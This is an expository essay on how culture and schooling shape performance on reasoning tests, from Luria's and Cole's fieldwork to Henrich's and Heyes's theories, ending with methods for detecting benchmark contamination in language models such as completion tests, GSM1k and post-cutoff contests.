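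The other reading is that they could reason in this way but did not accept the rules of the exercise. A logic problem requires people to treat a stranger's statement as true and to ignore everything else they know. The man who refused to discuss northern bears also said that people could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told them about it. He was reasoning quite carefully, but about a different question from the one Luria wanted him to answer. He had a rule about when to trust a report, applied it to the interviewer's claim, and concluded that he could not say.

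Luria's own conclusion lies between the two. He thought the villagers judged matters of direct concern to them very well and drew the conclusions that followed, but had not learned the syllogism as a way to draw inferences, which would mean they lacked a stored procedure.

The Kpelle gave similar replies. Cole and colleagues told one man that Spider and Black Deer, two characters from folk tales, always eat together and that Spider is eating, then asked him whether Black Deer is eating. The man objected that he had not been there. After hearing the question again, he said yes and explained that black deer spend all day eating leaves in the bush. An examiner who recorded only the answer would have credited him with a deduction, although by his own account he had relied on a fact about deer.

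Yet a group of village elders judged logical arguments without difficulty. They rejected the argument that because some animals in the bush are black deer, a man who has seen an animal there must have seen a black deer. The comparison is imperfect, because the elders worked together and judged finished arguments, while people interviewed alone had to draw the conclusion themselves. But the Kpelle also reasoned about imagined cases in daily life. A chief hearing a divorce case asked how a husband could have made a farm for a wife who had been away for a year and a half, and contrasted her with a wife who had stayed. Good players of a local board game planned captures by working through what their opponent might do next.

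Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole in Liberia, studied the reasons people gave as well as their answers. *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998) reproduces one of her problems: if everyone who owns a house pays house tax, and Boima pays no house tax, does Boima own a house? A person who reasons from the premises says no, while someone who relies on experience may say that he owns one but has no money for the tax. Scribner found that people who justified their answers from the premises were nearly always right, whether or not they had been to school. Schooling mainly changed how often people tried to solve the problem from its premises.

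In 2005 Dias, Roazzi and Harris tested this more directly by giving unfamiliar premises to Brazilian adults with little or no schooling. The adults reasoned from the premises more often when the interviewer set the problem on a distant planet. This setting made it clear that their own experience was irrelevant, but gave them no training in logic. The result favours the second reading, although the garbled repetitions that Luria collected suggest that keeping a self-contained verbal problem in mind may also take practice.

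### What counts as a good answer

Greenfield generalizes from cases like these to argue that every ability test relies on conventions about which answers have merit, what it means to know something, and how people communicate. A test can work in a new culture only if people there already share those conventions, and a good translation does not supply them.

Her best-known example comes from the Kpelle research. The researchers laid out 20 objects that they expected people to sort into foods, tools, containers and clothing. Participants instead put a potato with a knife, because the knife cuts the potato, and often explained that a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, the participants produced four tidy categories of five objects each. The anecdote doesn't include a count of how many people responded this way, but it shows that a low sorting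 score could have come from people who knew how to sort.

Greenfield encountered a different convention when she tested unschooled Wolof children in Senegal. She poured water from a wide beaker into a narrow one and asked whether the amount had changed. The children were silent when she asked, "Why do you say it is the same?", but when she asked why the water was the same, they gave reasons as good as those of children in Geneva. Children who had been to school could answer both questions. Greenfield thinks the unschooled children did not separate a statement about the water from the water itself, so a request to explain the statement made no sense to them.

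Multiple-choice tests have conventions that test-takers may not know. In southern Mexico, Greenfield and a colleague asked Zinacantec Maya participants, most with little or no schooling, to continue striped patterns. Participants did this very competently when they placed coloured sticks in a frame. When children were instead given three pieces of paper, each showing a possible continuation, they piled the papers up, turned them around or paired them off. They were trying to build something from the papers, because it was not obvious to them that an adult would give them two useless ones.

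Even how much people value new things can affect their performance on a test of unfamiliar problems. Greenfield (2019), in *Historical Evolution of Intelligence*, reports on three generations of young people in that Maya community, tested between 1969 and 2012. As trade and then schooling grew, the young became better at continuing patterns that local weavers did not use. In the first generation, calling a textile "different" was criticism, but by the early 1990s it was praise. The young may have improved because they reasoned better, or because they were more willing to try patterns that their grandparents would have thought wrong.

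These arguments apply most strongly where schooling differs. Greenfield predicts that highly educated people from different countries would share most of the relevant conventions. She also allows that a test may still help predict how well a newcomer will manage in the society that produced the test, since schools and offices there rely on the same conventions.

### Teaching before testing

If people lack the conventions, a tester can try to teach them. Lev Vygotsky, who helped Luria plan his expedition, proposed measuring what a child can do with help as well as alone. Luria's team offered some villagers help with a problem, then watched whether they could solve similar ones by themselves. Psychologists now call this approach dynamic assessment. The examiner usually gives a test, teaches the skills it requires, tests again, and reports either the second score or the gain.

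Sternberg (2017), in *Context sensitive cognitive and educational testing*, lists dynamic assessment among the methods that, used appropriately, can make tests more predictive while reducing differences between cultural groups. He and his colleagues had tried it in rural Tanzania, where they tested schoolchildren on tasks such as sorting and syllogisms, taught them for less than an hour, and tested them again. The children's scores improved, and their first and second scores correlated at only about 0.3. Many children therefore changed rank after a short lesson, which suggests that the first test had largely measured familiarity with the tasks.

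Gains are difficult to measure, however, because both scores contain error. When the two tests have equal spread and are equally reliable, the reliability of the gain is

(reliability of each test − correlation between the tests) / (1 − correlation between the tests).

If each test has a reliability of 0.8 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the reliability of the gain score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. Two fairly good tests would then produce a gain score that is mostly noise. Using the second score alone avoids this problem but again favors those who knew more at the start.

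Teaching also changes what the test measures. A child who has just learned a method for solving syllogisms may apply it to the next one from memory, and Gonthier warns that familiarization can inflate scores. He adds that a short lesson cannot replace years of handling geometric shapes at school. Even when two children receive the same lesson, the one who has seen something similar before will usually learn faster.

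### Evidence that the structure of ability is similar across countries

Some psychologists think that critics exaggerate the effects of culture. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham collected 97 sets of test data from 31 non-Western countries, covering more than 50,000 people. Most of the data sets yielded a single general factor in the first round of factor analysis, and nearly all the others did after a second round. In 2023 Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of measurement invariance across cultures and concluded that the results mostly supported a common structure of abilities.

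This is good evidence that *g* is not peculiar to Western samples. It also gives testers some reason to use a general score to compare people within a country.

A common factor structure does not make average scores comparable between countries. Suppose that an unfamiliar answer format lowers every matrix test score in one group by five points. The differences between the members' scores stay the same, so the test's correlations with other tests do too. Factor analysis therefore finds the same structure, even though the group's average is five points too low. Ruling this out requires equal intercepts, which many of the studies that support a common structure did not establish. Gonthier cites a review by Wicherts and colleagues, which found that Raven's matrices were less strongly linked to *g* in African samples than in Western ones, and found little support for invariance.

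A common factor could also arise partly from conventions that tests share. Children in the same country differ in how much schooling they have had, and those who have learned to sit still for a stranger's questions, accept odd premises and eliminate wrong options will do better on almost any test. That alone would make scores on different tests correlate.

A designer can see the facts in a test item and delete them, as Cattell deleted the phonographs and tennis courts. Procedures and conventions are harder to find because they are part of what the test-taker has to do with the item, and a designer who learned them in childhood may not notice them. A test with its facts removed therefore still contains procedures and conventions, and so do AI puzzle tests that assume only basic concepts.

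## Is reasoning itself learned from other people?

Test-takers learn the conventions and procedures of a test mostly from other people. Some anthropologists and psychologists think we learn much of what we call intelligence the same way. In their view, humans outdo other apes mainly because we learn from one another, and earlier generations pass down many of our thinking skills along with tools and recipes.

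The central idea is cumulative culture, which *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes as a process in which each generation learns selectively from the one before, recombines and filters what it has learned, and passes on a larger and better-adapted body of information. After enough generations, people have tools and practices that nobody could have worked out in one lifetime. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, made the idea widely known in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*.

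Supporters make claims of different strengths, with less evidence for the stronger ones. The most modest is that people get facts and tools from their culture. A stronger claim is that they also get habits of thought from it, including habits that help people do well on IQ tests. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that children learn some of the basic mechanisms of thought from other people.

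### Explorers who starved where other people lived well

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports the claim about facts and tools with cases of stranded Europeans. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the North West Passage with two ships, a select crew and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from the food tins. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived two winters.

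The Inuit methods were hard to guess. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found one of its breathing holes under the snow, smelled it to check that it was still in use, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

Other expeditions ended in similar ways. Henrich describes a party of 27 Americans who tried to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854 after ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. They broke their fishhook, failed to make another, and poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and six of them died. In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were starving even though they filled their stomachs with nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The BBC's *How do people learn to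 cook a poisonous plant safely?* reports that the Yandruwandha people made nardoo safer by roasting the spores, grinding them with water and exposing the cakes to ash. The Yandruwandha took King in, and he was the only one of the three to survive.

Boyd and colleagues call such cases a natural experiment, but the groups differed in more than knowledge. About 105 of Franklin's men left the ships, while Amundsen's crew had seven men. The region was unproductive even by Arctic standards, so expert hunters might also have failed to feed a hundred sick men there. Burke was a poor leader, and Australian Book Review contrasts him with John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory, who managed better in similar country. Disasters also make better stories than successes, so a fair test would need to include the expeditions that coped.

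The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better comparison. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For the next forty years they had no kayaks, no bows and no fish spears of the usual type, so they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful char in their streams. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they adopted them at once. The environment was the same throughout, and nothing suggests that the survivors had become worse at reasoning.

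### Errors in Henrich's examples

Some readers have dismissed this whole line of argument because Henrich's book contains mistakes. The charge dates from June 2019, when the blogger Scott Alexander published an enthusiastic review, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), and then a selection of readers' replies, Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019). One reader objected to a passage in which Henrich tells the stranded explorer that, having caught a seal, "you have to cook it". The reader wrote that the Inuit ate seal raw, so Henrich was making things up. Another replied that the Inuit seem to have eaten fresh meat raw but cooked some of what they brought back to camp. People in later online discussions expanded the complaint into a claim that Henrich had faked most of his evidence, which the original exchange does not support.

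Other corrections are more substantial. Another reader checked Henrich's sources on running and found that he had misdescribed how human breathing relates to stride. Several readers questioned whether Aboriginal Tasmanians had ever lost the ability to make fire. Henrich also suggested that hunters in Labrador who read cracks in burnt caribou bones were usefully randomizing where they hunted, but the anthropologists Lothar Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez had argued in 1983 that hunters who used such methods did not randomize.

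The most important challenge concerns cassava, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Amazon grate, wash and boil it, then leave it for a few days, which removes the last of the poison. Henrich argued that nobody could have noticed the slow harm that this final wait prevents, so people must have copied the custom on faith. Darna Dufour, who had done most of the research, told Mercier and Morin for *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the wait also gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, both of which people like. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because the custom already existed.

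The claim that people depend on inherited facts and tools still holds after these corrections. An Arctic explorer needs a lamp to melt sea ice for drinking water, whether or not he cooks his seal. The corrections also don't affect the Polar Inuit case or the experiments on apes and children. They weaken a different part of Henrich's argument, that people keep useful customs by copying them without judging them. If cooks keep a step because it improves the bread, the custom persists partly because of their own judgement.

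### Population size and toolkits

If tools accumulate through copying, the number of people who copy should matter. Muthukrishna and Henrich call a network of people who learn from one another a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that affect how fast such a network innovates: how much people interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas are.

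In 2004 Henrich built a model to explain why Tasmanian toolkits became simpler after the island lost contact with mainland Australia. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the community. Copies typically fall short by an amount α, but their quality varies by an amount β, so a lucky or talented learner occasionally surpasses the teacher. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

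β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

A larger community is more likely to produce an exceptional learner for the next generation to copy. If α is 7 times β, a community needs about 616 learners to keep average skill steady. For a harder skill, with α at 9 times β, it needs about 4,550. A population that shrank from 5,000 to 1,000 would lose the harder skill, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

Evidence from the Pacific fits the model fairly well. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and other marine foraging tools of ten island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. The relation between population and tool variety was loose; the Trobriand Islands, for example, had five times as many people as Tikopia but slightly fewer kinds of tool. Henrich cites research of this kind in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes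 Humans Smart?* as support for the collective brain.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) argues that the predicted relation between population size and cultural complexity holds only under implausible conditions and conflicts with much of the archaeological and ethnographic record. In many traditional societies, for instance, children learn mostly from their parents, who are rarely the best toolmakers. Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits varied with the riskiness of the environment, not with population size. Defenders of the relation answer that hunter-gatherers exchange ideas with neighbouring groups, so the size of one group is the wrong measure. They may be right, but the number of people in contact is much harder to establish for past societies, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

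Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes one in which successive "generations" of participants learned to tie climbing knots or to reproduce an image with editing software. Some participants could learn from several members of the previous generation, and others from fewer. By the last generation, the worst performer in the group with more teachers beat the best performer in the group with fewer. Ranking those participants by skill would have reflected differences in their teachers more than differences in their own ability.

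### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Comparing adult humans with apes cannot show where the human advantage began, because adults have had years of cultural learning. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues therefore tested 105 German children aged two and a half, who could not yet read and had not started school. They gave the children the same 16 tasks as 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, while the social tasks involved communicating, learning from a demonstration, and following a person's gaze or understanding their intentions.

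The children should have led on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social ones if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
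| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The averages match the second prediction, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Children beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, and fell behind chimpanzees only on the one that required skill with a stick. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be closer to reasoning than to social learning.

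The scoring also affects the size of the gaps between species. On most of the physical tasks, an animal could score a third or a half by guessing, which narrows the differences between species' averages. In the social average, a third of the weight goes to just three trials, which tested copying a demonstrated solution. Without those trials, the social gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 points to about 20.

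*Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (de Waal, Boesch and colleagues, 2008), a letter to *Science*, objected that the children had a parent beside them and a tester of their own species, whereas the apes faced a human through a barrier. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the apes were bolder with strangers than the children, and that boldness did not predict social scores. They also said that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. This reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the largest difference in the table is closer to a difference in preference than in ability.

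The chimpanzees in the earlier study were ten years old on average, so *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from two to four. At two, the children did about as well as the apes on physical tasks and better on social ones. By four, the children were ahead on both, while the apes had not improved on the physical tasks. The children may have pulled ahead because they had an early talent for learning from others and had used it for two years, or because human brains keep developing for longer. Either would produce this pattern, so the study can't be used to distinguish between them.

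### Habits of thought that IQ tests reward

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that cumulative culture also makes individuals better at solving problems. Their clearest example is number systems. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", and others used body parts to count as far as 10, 12, 17 or 28. Written numerals, zero, fractions and algebra came later, and they let schoolchildren solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not have solved.

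The Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon have no exact words for numbers above about five. In a 2004 study they cite, Pierre Pica and colleagues found that Mundurukú speakers could compare and add large groups of dots approximately, much as French participants could, but failed at exact subtraction once the numbers went past four or five. People apparently have a rough sense of quantity without number words, but need a counting system learned from others to do exact arithmetic.

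Henrich and Muthukrishna apply the same idea to IQ. In a 2016 paper, they argued that modern societies train people in abstract problem-solving, working memory and pattern recognition because these skills bring success in schools and offices. Psychologists find that people who are good at one of these skills tend to be good at the others, and infer a single inborn intelligence, but the skills may go together because one society teaches them all. Children in foraging societies learn to find their way through forests and deserts instead, and often get worse at it when they attend school. The rise in IQ scores fits this account but doesn't prove it, just as it doesn't prove Flynn's account of scientific spectacles.

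The high heritability of IQ may seem to rule out a cultural origin. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argued in 2022 that it does not. In its simplest form,

heritability = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance).

Suppose the genetic and environmental variances are both 100, so that heritability is 50%. If a government then gives every child much the same schooling and the environmental variance falls to 25, heritability rises to 80%, even though every child learned the skill at school. This can happen because heritability describes why people within a population differ from one another, not how they all came to have the skill.

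This argument removes an objection, but it does not show that the skills are cultural. There is strong direct evidence that arithmetic is cultural and that schooling affects test scores. The evidence that the general factor, *g*, is largely a by-product of what a society teaches is much weaker, particularly since researchers using factor analysis have found a similar factor in many non-Western countries.

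### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes distinguishes the mind's grist, which is what people think about, from its mills, the mechanisms that process it. Most researchers accept that culture supplies grist. Heyes argues that culture also builds some of the mills, which she calls "gadgets" to contrast them with instincts.

Heyes uses reading as her model. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for us to have evolved genes for it, yet learning to read gives a child a fast, automatic mechanism with its own specialized brain area. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds develop in a similar way. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a related view, in which the genetic changes were small adjustments to social tolerance, attention, working memory and self-control, and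 the rest came from a carefully organized environment.

In their review of Henrich's book, Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to his general view of human success. But Henrich thinks natural selection gave people specialized abilities for learning from others, while Heyes thinks people largely learn those abilities too.

Some of the best evidence for Heyes's position comes from deaf people in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Early versions had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that older signers, who had grown up with these versions, were worse than younger ones at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. When they were tested again two years after the first test, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better. Learning the signs may have given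 them the ability, as Heyes would say, or helped them use an ability they already had.

Even if Heyes is right about understanding other minds, her main examples do not include the kind of reasoning that matrix puzzles require. Someone could accept all of them and still think the ability to combine steps into a new solution is inborn.

### Theories that start with individual reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues instead that reasoning is an evolved ability. In his account, humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", in which they overcome the defences of other species by reasoning about cause and effect. A plant's poison evolves over thousands of generations, but a person can discover in one afternoon that soaking removes it, too fast for the plant to evolve a new defence. Culture is also important in his theory. He argues that know-how is unusually worth sharing because the giver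 keeps it, and that language makes sharing easy, so reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together.

Boyd and colleagues reply that if intelligence were enough, a clever castaway should be able to work out how to live in the Arctic. This is a good argument against a theory of lone geniuses, but Pinker allows for generations of shared discoveries. Somebody also had to make each improvement before anyone could copy it, and a reader whose reply Slate Star Codex collected argued that passing on inventions is worth nothing without the ability to invent.

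Researchers still disagree about how much those inventors understood. Henrich describes cooks in the Americas who put wood ash in their corn. The ash releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but when interviewers asked about it, the cooks said it was just their custom. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, participants moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, each starting from the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster over the generations, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. Passing on written theories did not help, partly because it narrowed what the next person tried. But the wheel had only a few movable weights, and trial and error might work less well for something as complex as a kayak. Louis Liebenberg studied Kalahari hunters who reason in detail from a few tracks to where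 an animal has gone, and who argue with one another over rival explanations.

Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists propose that infants are born with core knowledge, a small set of basic concepts about objects, number, space and other agents, which designers of AI puzzles have since used. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and visibly added another. The babies looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two, which suggests they expected two. Newly hatched chicks pass comparable tests, with much less time to learn about objects than five-month-olds have had. If Spelke is right, culture adds to concepts people are born with, which would also explain why Mundurukú speakers could add dots approximately without words for the totals.

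Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, also holds that reasoning comes before knowledge. It explains why children in the same classroom learn different amounts, which cultural accounts tend to neglect. Its weakness is that learning also seems to improve reasoning. Schooling raises scores on fluid tests, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* adds that people who have acquired a rich culture may learn more effectively on their own.

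Social learning and individual reasoning may have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, whose wild relatives are sociable, with Bornean ones, whose wild relatives are more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems by themselves. If this is because their ancestors learned more from others, then selection for social learning also improved individual reasoning.

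### Whether knowledge and reasoning can be separated

If culture supplies only facts and tools, knowledge and reasoning ability are hard to separate in practice but easy to separate in principle. Franklin's sailors may have reasoned as well as the Netsilik, and a tester could compare them by giving both groups all the facts that a problem requires. Pinker's and Cattell's theories also imply that knowledge and reasoning ability can be separated in principle, although Cattell's predicts that they will be correlated.

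Core knowledge would give testers a common starting point, since they could build puzzles from concepts that everyone has. But simple objects and small quantities are only enough for fairly simple puzzles, and people are likely to use learned methods on harder ones.

If culture also supplies habits of thought, even a test made entirely of new puzzles measures both reasoning ability and what people have learned from others. A Mundurukú adult and a French accountant would perform differently on a new subtraction problem because only the accountant had learned to count exactly. Testers could still compare people who had learned the same procedures, or teach the procedures first, though teaching brings its own difficulties.

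The most radical consequence follows from Heyes's view. If people learn part of how to reason from others, then there is no fact about how well an adult reasons apart from what she has learned, just as there is no fact about how well she reads apart from having learned to read. Subtracting everything she has learned would leave someone who could not understand the questions on a reasoning test.

Yet the definition of reasoning as working out an answer that is not stored does not depend on where the ability came from. A reader who learned every letter from other people can still understand a sentence nobody has written before. Similarly, a person who learned to reason from her parents and teachers can work out something none of them knew, and a tester can try to find out whether she worked out the answer or remembered it.

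## Changing known questions and writing new ones

A tester can find out whether someone worked out an answer or remembered it by asking a question that person has never seen. This is harder with a language model, because developers rarely publish their training data and testers usually have to guess what it contains. Most methods therefore compare the model's score on questions that may have been in its training data with its score on equally hard questions that probably were not. In the recall-or-solve formula, the second set of questions is meant to reduce the chance of recall to zero without changing the chance of solving.

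### How test questions reach a model

Developers copy much of their pretraining text from the public web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so a developer who leaves out the original may still train on copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination based on what reaches the model.

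| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, even if reworded | A public test copied to a forum | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The source of the question | The published case report behind a medical question | Require facts from several sources |
| Temporal | The later outcome | News of a discovery that the model has to "predict" | Ask about things still unknown when training ended |
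| Distributional | The pattern of the question | Many word problems with the same structure | Change the details and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A solution on the web or in a leftover file | Isolate the model and read its logs |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Distributional contamination is the most debatable type, because a model that has learned a pattern has stored a procedure, which is often what people want from it. Angulo and colleagues allow for this by counting earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score by some means other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Earlier practice on ratio problems doesn't matter to a teacher who wants a model to solve them, but it does matter to a researcher who presents the same score as evidence of reasoning.

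### Looking for traces of a test

The simplest check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test, but this misses text that poses the same problem in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched for text similar in meaning to each test question, then had a second language model judge whether the match would teach the solution. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of contest programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

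The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because the exercises are typically common tasks, such as writing a function that flattens a nested list. An experienced programmer has probably seen an equivalent of most of them too.

Their training experiment is more worrying. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both those questions and the other half. When only 4 in 10,000 training examples were reworded questions, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test of detective stories did not improve, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test and might have shown no gain even if its reasoning had improved. The model seems to have learned a procedure that works on MuSR and little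 else. New MuSR questions would not reveal this, because the procedure works on them too.

If the training data are secret, testers can check the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a question, since memorized text tends to get a high probability. This method needs a threshold for "high", which can change with the model and the comparison texts (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Later training can also erase the signal, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). A more direct check is to give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can supply the rest.

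### Reinforcement learning on a contaminated test

That check helped explain a strange result from 2025. Several groups had found that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and the same training did little for Meta's Llama models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. The model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed no questions and answered 2% correctly.

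They then repeated the reinforcement learning on randomly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized.

The completion test shows that MATH-500 was almost certainly in Qwen's training data. The explanation for the random-reward results is less certain, because the new problems contained only arithmetic and so differed from MATH-500 in content as well as familiarity. Much of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting during training to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score.

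### Fresh questions that match an old test

By 2024, GSM8K's school word problems had been public for three years, and many researchers suspected that models had memorized some of them. Scale AI hired people to write a new set, GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team matched its 1,205 problems to the old ones. Each writer saw three old problems and wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps. The team then discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large as in GSM8K.

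People trying to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were probably no harder.

The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models consistently scored lower. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, but Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve the problems without having seen them. Mistral's largest model did equally well on both sets, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A small drop does not prove that a model's training data were clean, because a model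 that can solve 95% of the questions without recall can gain at most 5 points from it.

The gap between the two scores gives an estimate of recall. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 80% on the old test and 72% on the new one. It has no new answers to recall, so its chance of solving a question is 0.72. Rearranging the recall-or-solve formula gives

recall = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score) = 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29.

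The model recalls about 29% of the old answers, but its score fell by only 8 points because it could have solved most of the questions it recalls without recall. With tests the size of GSM8K and GSM1k, sampling error alone means the recalled share could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%.

The weak point is the assumption that the new questions are equally hard. Small differences in difficulty change the estimate a lot.

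| New questions compared with old | Chance of solving an old question | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points easier | 69% | 35% |
| Equally hard | 72% | 29% |
| 3 points harder | 75% | 20% |
| 8 points harder | 80% | 0% |

The new questions must also be about topics as common as those in the old ones. A writer might replace a problem about sweets with one about share prices. Both could take the same two steps and be equally easy for an adult, but a model may have been trained on far more problems about sweets. Its score would then fall even if it had never memorized an answer, and testing the questions on people would not reveal why.

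### Contests held after training ends

Contest organizers write new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest. If the contest takes place after a model's training cut-off (the date of the latest material in its training data), the model cannot have stored the answers. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its cut-off. MathArena tests models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Its developers reported in 2025 that many models did suspiciously well on an older contest, but the best ones also did well on new and harder contests.

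The older contest was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, note that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The completion test suggests the same explanation. The mathematical Qwen model, when given the first 80% of each question, completed 57% of the 2024 questions exactly and 17% of the 2025 ones. Each year has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than 3 percentage points.

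A steady score across the cut-off is weaker evidence than a drop. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that whether scores drop depends heavily on how the questions are written. When a language model wrote questions from scientific papers, scores did not fall after the cut-off, even though the earlier papers were provably in the training data. Memorized procedures also help on a new contest, because organizers often reuse familiar types of problem.

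### New names, new numbers and useless facts

A tester can also edit an old question instead of waiting for a contest. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The new numbers were kept in a similar range to limit any effect of harder arithmetic, so the drop probably reflects some stored answers. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

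They also took the variation among versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, but luck alone can produce gaps as large as the ones they found. One model scored 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst, and another 15 points higher. Across 50 such sets, a model with exactly an 80% chance of solving each question would typically score about 18 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

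In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on small models that they had deliberately contaminated by training them on text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of competition problems. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same level as without contamination. The method worked perfectly here because these models had no mathematical ability and could only answer from memory. Larger models can both recall answers and solve problems, so their results are harder to interpret.

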